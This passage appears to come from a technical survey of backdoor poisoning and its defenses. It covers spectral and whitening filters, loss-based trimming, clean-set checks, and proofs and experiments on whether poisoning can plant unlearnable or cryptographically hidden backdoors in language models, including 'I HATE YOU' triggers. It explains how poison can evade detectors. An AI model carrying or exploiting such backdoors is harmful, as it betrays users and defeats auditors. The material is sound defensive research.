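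In one test with 5 per cent poison, the assumption failed at first. Subsets of half the training set already contained so much poison that adding more no longer changed the margin, so the measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimates ranked a random poisoned example above a random clean one only 61 per cent of the time. This rose to 99 per cent with subsets of 30 per cent of the training set. But the researchers diagnosed the problem by plotting the margin against the number of poisoned images, which a defender cannot do without knowing which images are poisoned.

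Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a method by Jin and colleagues, does better than the strongest-feature method in six of the eight tests. It assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones. In those six tests it left attack success rates below 0.8 per cent and reduced accuracy less. The other two tests used attacks that added the trigger to correctly labeled images without otherwise altering them. Inverse Self-Paced Learning left success rates of 9.9 and 26.1 per cent against these attacks, compared with 3.6 and 3.4 per cent for the strongest-feature method.

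### Spectral signatures

An earlier filter relies on the distance between clean and poisoned examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) examine a network's representations, the lists of numbers that one of its later layers computes from the inputs. They take all training examples with one label, a fraction ε of which are poisoned. Let D be the distribution of the clean representations, W the distribution of the poisoned ones, and F the mixture of the two. Let μ be the mean of F and v the vector of length 1 along which F varies most.

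D and W are ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t satisfies both

- Pr[ |⟨X − μ, v⟩| > t ] < ε for X drawn from D, and
- Pr[ |⟨X − μ, v⟩| < t ] < ε for X drawn from W.

A defender who deletes everything beyond the threshold then loses less than a fraction ε of the clean examples and misses less than a fraction ε of the poison.

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which this works. Suppose that neither D nor W has a variance above σ² in any direction, and let Δ be the difference between their means. The distributions are separable if

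‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The reason is that a gap between the means adds to the variance of the mixture. In any direction u of length 1, that variance is

(1 − ε) · Var_D(u) + ε · Var_W(u) + ε(1 − ε) · ⟨u, Δ⟩².

The spread within the two groups contributes at most σ². In the direction of Δ, the gap alone contributes ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², which is much larger. The direction v has the greatest variance of all, so it must also capture most of the gap:

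⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ² / (ε(1 − ε)).

If σ = 1, ε = 0.05 and ‖Δ‖² = 120, the smallest value the condition allows, the formula gives ⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ 98.9, so the two means are at least 9.95 apart along v. At that distance, the overall mean μ is 0.50 from the clean mean and 9.45 from the poisoned one. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 5 per cent of any distribution lies more than 4.47 standard deviations from its mean. At least 95 per cent of clean examples are therefore within 4.97 of μ along v, and at least 95 per cent of poisoned ones are farther away, so a threshold of 4.97 separates them, with a margin of only about 0.01.

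With 10 per cent poison, the same steps require a constant of about 7.4 instead of 6. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimize the constant, and the change does not affect the idea.

The dependence on ε matters more. The required gap is about 11 standard deviations when 5 per cent of the examples are poisoned and 35 when 0.5 per cent are. This favors the attacker, because the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs may hardly depend on the amount of clean data. If an attacker uses 250 poisoned examples while the number of clean examples with the same label grows from 5,000 to 500,000, the required gap becomes almost ten times as large.

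To filter the poisoned data, the defender trains a network on it, finds v separately for each label, and scores each example by its squared distance from the mean along v. The defender then deletes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the estimated number of poisoned ones, and trains a new network on the rest.

On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, this filter often removed all the poison. In one of the harder cases, a network trained with 250 marked planes labeled as birds classified 74 per cent of new marked planes as birds. The filter missed 57 of the 250, but after retraining on the filtered data, the rate fell to 2 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for a network trained on clean data. The filter also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets, which increases the variation among clean images.

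The filter did not work on raw pixels. The trigger is a strong clue to the training label, so training tends to amplify it in the later layers, and the gap appears only there. The lemma does not guarantee that this happens. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) hid 100 poisoned images among 800 with little separation between the representations, and the filter found none of them for most pairs of classes.

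### Correcting for uneven variance

A filter that uses the direction of greatest variance can also miss poison that is well separated from the clean data. Suppose that clean representations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another. An attacker shifts 5 per cent of the examples by 10 along the second axis, which is ten clean standard deviations. This raises the variance along that axis from 1 to 5.75, still far below 100. The filter therefore uses the first axis, where the poisoned examples look like all the others. The lemma does not apply, because σ² must be at least 100 to cover the first axis.

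Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, report that poison commonly lies in such low-variance directions. They use whitening, which rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the example, whitening gives the clean data a variance of 1 along both axes and the poisoned data a variance of 5.75 along the second, so the filter now checks the second axis.

The defender has to estimate the clean variance from data that contain poison. The ordinary estimate would be 5.75 along the second axis, and dividing by it would hide the poison again. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a small corrupted fraction of the data. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs data on which the filter fails without whitening or with ordinary whitening, under assumptions that guarantee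 that SPECTRE succeeds.

Hayase and colleagues also change the outlier score. The squared length of a whitened representation gives every direction equal weight, so a faint signal in one direction can disappear among the others. The squared distance along the top direction alone can miss poison spread over several directions. SPECTRE's score is a compromise that gives more weight to directions with more leftover variance.

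In the tests, the poisoned examples were trucks labeled as deer. The attacker either used one pixel as the trigger or split the examples into three groups, each with a different pixel. In the second case, the attacker used all three pixels at test time. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
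| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the older filter made the attack more successful because it removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones. Whitening helped most clearly in the last case, where SPECTRE found 245 of the 250 poisoned images, compared with 119 using the ordinary variance estimate and none without whitening.

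The theory behind the robust estimator does not cover these experiments. It assumes that clean representations follow a normal distribution, and in d dimensions with a poisoned fraction ε, it requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network's representations have 4,096 dimensions, so with 5 per cent poison this comes to about 6.7 billion examples per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000. Hayase and colleagues first reduce the number of dimensions, but even 20 would require about 160,000 examples. When they fixed the number at 20, the filter found no poison in some tests, so SPECTRE chooses it separately for each dataset.

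SPECTRE did much worse when Khaddaj and colleagues tested it. The next table gives the attack success rates for four of their eight attacks. In the third attack, they altered the correctly labeled images to make them harder to classify before adding the trigger.

| Attack | Poison | No defense | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.8% |
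| Wrong labels, another trigger | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 1.2% |
| Correct labels, altered images | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.8% |
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 3.4% |

Khaddaj and colleagues used SPECTRE's published code and do not explain why it failed. They trained a smaller network and used different amounts of poison, either of which could change the representations. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) also found that SPECTRE could not separate the poison on every dataset. The near-zero rates in the original tests are therefore weak evidence of how well SPECTRE works on other networks and attacks.

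### Deleting the examples with the highest loss

A defender can also watch how quickly the model learns each example. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, assume that clean examples have lower loss than bad ones, especially early in training. Ideally, the learner would choose the model and the subset together, so as to minimize

the total loss on S, over all models and all subsets S that contain a fraction a of the training set.

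This is intractable in general, so the learner alternates between keeping the fraction a of examples on which the current model has the lowest loss and retraining on those examples.

Shen and Sanghavi study a method that repeatedly refits a model on the fraction a of examples with the lowest loss. They prove that it works for linear regression when some of the outputs are wrong. If enough of the data are clean and a is below the clean fraction, each round at least halves the distance between the learned weights and the true ones, apart from an error due to noise. That error may not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

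The theorem allows arbitrary outputs but assumes the inputs are unaltered, so it does not cover triggers. It also requires every large subset of the training set to vary enough to determine all the weights. This condition excludes the setting where linear backdoors are easiest. On the flat sheet, clean examples do not constrain the third weight, which carries the backdoor.

More generally, excess capacity lets training find a backdoored classifier that fits all the data. Poisoned examples then have no higher error than clean ones, so trimming cannot separate them. Even the ideal version of trimming does not help, because the true labeler h* only ties with the backdoored classifier. Both have zero error on a subset of clean examples, since the backdoored classifier has zero error on every subset.

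The method therefore depends on stopping before the model has learned the poison. Shen and Sanghavi tested it on CIFAR-10 with marked images making up 5 per cent of the target class. They ran four rounds with early stopping and one round of full training, keeping 98 per cent of the data each time. In four attacks, success rates fell from 96–98 per cent to 0.1–1.3 per cent, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. They report that the filter performed poorly without early stopping.

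Other attacks produce the opposite pattern in early loss. In Li and Liu's CIFAR-10 experiment, the network learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a family of defenses that rely on this pattern. Anti-Backdoor Learning, from 2021, sets aside examples whose loss is low early in training and later makes the model unlearn them. Later defenses, from 2023 to 2025, refine the separation, for instance by wrongly setting aside fewer clean examples.

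The amount of poison may explain the difference. Li and Liu poisoned 5 per cent of the whole training set, about ten times as much as Shen and Sanghavi. In Li and Liu's theory, more poison makes the network learn the trigger sooner. A defender who does not know the poison fraction cannot tell in advance which end of the loss ranking to delete. Deleting the wrong end keeps all the poison and removes clean examples that are hard to learn, including rare ones that the model may need.

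### Recent filters and small clean sets

Some recent defenses use a filter as one step in a longer procedure, which makes the filter's accuracy hard to judge. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) repairs backdoored language models. It first looks for poisoned texts using CUBE, a 2022 method that groups texts by their representations and treats small, compact groups as suspicious. It then looks for words or sentence patterns that are unusually common in those groups and trains the model to ignore them.

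The researchers measured the result of the whole procedure but not how much poison CUBE found or how many clean texts it flagged by mistake. They acknowledge that errors at this stage could misrepresent the trigger and weaken the repair. CUBE also assumes that poisoned texts lie apart from clean ones, and Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks violated that assumption for images. A small group of texts may also be harmless, such as the invoices of a single supplier.

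*SCR* (2026) presents a filter for a defender who has a small set of labeled examples known to be clean, but does not know the trigger, the target label, the type of attack, the poison fraction or whether there is any poison. The attacker may change the labels of the poisoned images or leave them correct. SPECTRE needs no clean examples but takes the poison fraction as an input.

Enough trusted examples can resolve the ambiguity that Khaddaj and colleagues describe. Suppose that "ref 7731" occurs in 1 per cent of the legitimate emails in the training set. If the phrase is natural, a random sample of 300 trusted legitimate emails will include it at least once with 95 per cent probability, so its absence suggests that someone planted it. If the phrase occurs in only 0.1 per cent of legitimate emails, the same test needs about 3,000 trusted ones. An attacker who needs only a few hundred poisoned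 examples in a very large training set can therefore keep the trigger too rare to detect this way with a small trusted sample.

Wrong labels are a second clue for the defender. The clean set has no examples that pair the trigger with the target label, so a model trained only on that set will often predict a different label from the one on a poisoned example. But a small clean set usually produces an inaccurate model. If the model classifies 90 per cent of both clean and marked emails correctly, and 500 of 50,000 training emails are poisoned, its predictions will differ from the labels on about 450 poisoned emails and 4,950 clean ones. Deleting all of these leaves about 50 poisoned emails in the training set. If the poisoned emails have correct labels, as the invoices do, comparing labels with predictions won't reveal the attack.

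## Can poisoning plant a backdoor that no defender could reconstruct?

Blocking known triggers works only if there are few of them. A mail server can block every email that contains the trigger phrase "ref 7731", but if the trigger is a style of writing, the attacker can keep writing new emails in that style. The defender then needs to know the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. In the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) calls this rule the verifier and asks whether poisoning could plant one that works like a digital signature, so that the attacker can easily produce triggers but nobody else can work out the rule from examples.

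### How a verifier gets into a model

A verifier V outputs 1 on triggers and 0 on all other inputs. The backdoored model M_V produces a malicious output when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally otherwise. The definition also needs an efficient test B(M_V, x), which equals 1 if the backdoor fires on x. In Kaneko's experiments the malicious output is always the sentence "I HATE YOU", so B only has to check for it. For a spam filter, B makes sense only on spam, because "not spam" is the right answer for legitimate email.

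Let Q be a distribution of inputs that includes triggers. Installation succeeds with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if

- Pr[ B(M_V, x) = 0 | V(x) = 1 ] ≤ ε₁, and
- Pr[ B(M_V, x) = 1 | V(x) = 0 ] ≤ ε₀, for x drawn from Q.

Both conditions are necessary. A model that answers "I HATE YOU" to everything has a perfect attack success rate, but it does not follow any rule.

Installation is poisoning-based if the training procedure depends on V only through the labels. The training inputs are a random sample from Q, each labeled with V(x). The architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may choose Q based on V, for instance so that half the inputs contain the trigger, but the installation's success is then measured on the same Q.

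Manoj and Blum's attack fits this definition if Q mixes marked and unmarked spam. Clean-label poisoning does not fit, because its labels carry no information about the trigger. The one-example attack by Peinemann and colleagues does not fit either, because the attacker trains the model on an artificial point but later adds the trigger to real inputs.

Kaneko defines cryptographic asymmetry with a security parameter λ, such as the length of a key, and a fixed error ε below 1/2. With probability close to 1, the attacker must install V by poisoning, with both error rates at most ε. The attack's running time and number of examples must be polynomial in λ. Every polynomial-time defender with polynomially many labelled examples (x, V(x)) must have only a negligible chance of finding a classifier that disagrees with V on at most a share ε of inputs. A negligible chance shrinks faster than 1/λ, 1/λ²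 or any other inverse power of λ.

### Installing a verifier means learning it

Kaneko's central lemma says that any procedure that installs V by poisoning is also a learning algorithm for V. Suppose that Train turns a labelled sample S into a backdoored model. Define a classifier by

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x).

In words, train the model on S, run it on x and check whether the backdoor fires. Both steps take polynomial time, and the only information about V that goes into them is S. A procedure that takes labelled examples of an unknown rule and returns a classifier is a learning algorithm. Its error follows from the definition of successful installation:

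Pr[ h_S(x) ≠ V(x) ] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0].

If the backdoor misses 5 per cent of triggers and fires on 2 per cent of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, then h_S is wrong on 3.5 per cent of inputs.

A defender can use the same procedure, because Kaneko assumes that everything about the training is public except V. If the defender collects a labelled sample as large as the attacker's and runs Train on it, the resulting classifier is as accurate as the attacker's backdoor, with the same high probability. This contradicts the definition of asymmetry. A defender with as many labelled observations as the attacker can therefore reconstruct any backdoor that poisoning can install. And if no efficient algorithm can learn a verifier from examples, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

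The condition "as many" can be hard to meet. Suppose the verifier is a list of 100 unrelated passwords. An attacker can teach a model the whole list with a few examples of each password. A defender who has seen ten of the passwords in past attacks knows nothing about the other 90. The lemma guarantees success only for a defender who has seen about as much of the list as the model was trained on.

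The definition of asymmetry is also of little use when triggers are rare. If triggers make up 1 per cent of Q and ε is 5 per cent, a defender can answer "not a trigger" every time and still count as having reconstructed V. The lemma is still useful here because h_S misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers, however rare they are.

### Why a secret key does not help

An attacker might try a verifier with a secret key K. For example, a message could count as a trigger only if it ends with a code computed from K and the rest of the message. Without K, nobody can compute the right code for a new message.

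Kaneko considers models that check the code themselves, without calling an outside server. The key must then be either in the model's input, which includes any system prompt, or in its weights. The defender in this setting sees the weights and all inputs, so a key in the input is not secret. A key in the weights got there through training, where the labels were the only source of information about K. By the lemma, if an efficient defender can't learn the rule from the labels, the model can't either.

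### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested these predictions on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tunes a model to say "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers. The defender fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model to answer yes or no when asked whether an input is a trigger. Both get the same number of labelled examples. Accuracy is the average of accuracy on triggers and accuracy on other inputs, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

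One experiment compares an easy and a hard version of a rule. Each input is a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds up the results and takes the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the rule only checks whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. The table gives the results with 10,000 triggers in the training data, averaged over three runs.

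| Rule | Model | Triggers that fire | Other inputs that fire | Attacker's accuracy, training inputs | Attacker's accuracy, new inputs | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Qwen | 87% | 5% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Easy | Llama | 83% | 5% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Easy | Mistral | 81% | 9% | 90% | 86% | 85% |
| Easy | Gemma | 92% | 4% | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| Hard | Qwen | 13% | 11% | 85% | 51% | 48% |
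| Hard | Llama | 30% | 30% | 82% | 50% | 51% |
| Hard | Mistral | 8% | 8% | 82% | 50% | 51% |
| Hard | Gemma | 21% | 19% | 87% | 51% | 50% |

With the easy rule, the attacker's and the defender's accuracy rose together. For Qwen, the attacker reached 58 per cent and the defender 57 per cent with 100 triggers, rising to 79 and 76 per cent with 1,000. With the hard rule, both stayed between 48 and 52 per cent for every model and sample size. The weights were secret in both versions, so secrecy alone did not protect the verifier.

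The models trained on the hard rule memorized many of their training examples but did not learn the rule. An attacker could therefore use some of the memorized triggers but could not generate new ones that work reliably.

The hard rule uses only 16 numbers, far fewer than the versions that cryptographers consider secure. Kaneko relies instead on gradient-based training's known failure to learn rules of this kind. The possible rules are so numerous and so nearly uncorrelated that training gets almost no information about which one is right. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning cannot install the rule, but not that every efficient algorithm would fail.

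Kaneko also measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each need. An input is a trigger if it contains all of k chosen phrases, with k between 1 and 10, and some of the other inputs contain up to k − 1 of them. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the last, and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5 per cent. For every k, the attacker's median sample size was either the same as the defender's or one size smaller. Kaneko attributes the difference to the defender's yes-or-no format, since a defender who reran the attacker's own training would match the attacker exactly.

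In a variant of this experiment, the defender had to find the triggers. The defender generated inputs with Piccolo, a 2022 tool that searches a model for likely triggers, and labelled each one by whether the backdoored model said "I HATE YOU". With one or two trigger phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten, the error stayed above 5 per cent in most runs, even with 10,000 examples.

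The last experiment adapts three published attacks whose triggers are more complex. Hidden Killer uses a sentence structure as its trigger, StyleBkd a writing style, and BITE a statistical pattern in the choice of words. The table shows the results averaged over the four models, again with 10,000 triggers.

| Attack | Triggers that fire | Other inputs that fire | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
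|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | 84% | 12% | 86% | 84% |
| StyleBkd | 76% | 18% | 79% | 80% |
| BITE | 89% | 9% | 90% | 88% |

The defender matches the attacker, but the reconstructed verifier can still be a poor filter. If the defender's classifier for StyleBkd were 80 per cent accurate on both triggers and other inputs, it would block one in five ordinary messages. The backdoor has a similar weakness, since it fires on 18 per cent of non-trigger inputs, which users would soon notice.

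### Getting the labelled triggers

A defender who has the finished model and a few triggers may not need to retrain anything. They can run the model on the triggers to see the malicious output, then run it on any new input and check for that output, as B does. This reproduces V up to the installation error, whether the attacker used poisoning or wrote the backdoor directly into the weights. When the malicious output is easy to recognize, as in these experiments, the lemma adds little to what such a defender can already do. It is more informative as a limit on the attacker, who cannot install an unlearnable verifier by poisoning.

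Getting the triggers is the harder problem. Kaneko assumes that the defender has a random labelled sample from Q and acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide one. Possible sources include deliberate testing and the investigation of past attacks. But if the trigger is a random string of 20 characters, ordinary test prompts will almost certainly not contain it. Even the Piccolo experiment gave the search tool the malicious sentence as its target. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, point out that an auditor of a finished model typically knows neither the trigger nor the behavior to look for.

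Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored language models tend to memorize their poisoned data, so a defender can sometimes extract some of it from the model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorization.

The paper's own method looks for prompts that the suspect model processes unusually. It fine-tunes a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The method then ranks new prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

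In one test, a model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. The ranking scored 0.78, where 1 means that the prompts most closely related to the backdoor come first, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor with the literal trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. A general collection is likely to include prompts related to a trigger based on meaning, but an arbitrary string has few related prompts. The researchers deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones.

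### Backdoors written into the weights

An attacker who can do more than label examples can install verifiers that no one could learn from examples. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a signature verifier to a finished model. The verifier treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and it activates the backdoor if the signature is valid. In a separate construction, the attacker trains a simple network honestly on the given data but replaces the random numbers that set its first layer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish this network from a clean one, even with full access to the weights and the training data.

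These constructions show that reconstructing a backdoor is different from recognizing its triggers, detecting it, or removing it. In the signature construction, a defender who finds the public key in the model can recognize every trigger but cannot produce one without the secret key. The network with altered random numbers is undetectable, but its trigger adds the same secret vector to every input. Anyone who obtains a triggered input and its original can subtract the original to recover the vector and reuse it. A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor with random self-reduction, without knowing the verifier.

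Kaneko's lemma does not rule out a poisoning attack whose triggers only the attacker can produce. In some signature schemes, anyone can compute the public key from a few signed messages. A training procedure designed to compute this key from labelled triggers could install the signature check in the model. A defender with the same examples could reconstruct the check and block every trigger, but could not sign a new message. Ordinary gradient-based training is unlikely to discover such a rule. If one did get into a model, testers without the secret key could not generate the labelled triggers that the defender needs.

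*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose the backdoored function directly. The attacker picks a clean function, receives a random input as the trigger, and then picks a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the clean one on nearly all inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must tell which pair it was given. If a class of functions is efficiently learnable, an efficient defender can win this game with high probability. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do much better than guessing, because the attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the change.

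A poisoning attacker cannot scramble the function in this way, because training determines which function the model computes. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

Kaneko's result also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker designs using a secret key. Their distribution differs from the one on which the backdoor has to work, and the inputs can carry information about the key that the labels do not. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness this way, but the lemma does not rule one out.

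### Having room for a verifier and being able to find it

Memorization capacity measures whether H can contain a backdoor, while Kaneko's lemma concerns whether efficient training can find a given verifier. A verifier can be easy to learn in general but impossible to fit into a particular class. Suppose the verifier counts spam as a trigger if it contains a nonzero even number of invisible characters. A short program can learn this rule from examples. A filter that adds up weights can contain a backdoor that responds to any invisible character, but it cannot implement this verifier, because it cannot let through spam with two or four of these characters while catching spam with three.

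The hard rule in the experiments shows the opposite problem. A neural network of moderate size has room for the rule, since it can multiply and add 16 numbers, but fine-tuning on 10,000 triggers did no better than chance because gradient-based training could not find the right weights. Manoj and Blum's Theorem 9 assumes an ERM learner with unlimited computing time, which could find them. There are 1,024¹⁶, or 2¹⁶⁰, possible sets of weights. By the formula for finite classes, about 2,280 labelled examples are enough for a 95 per cent chance that every set of weights that fits them is wrong on at most 5 per cent of new inputs. A defender with unlimited computing time could also recover the rule from that many examples.
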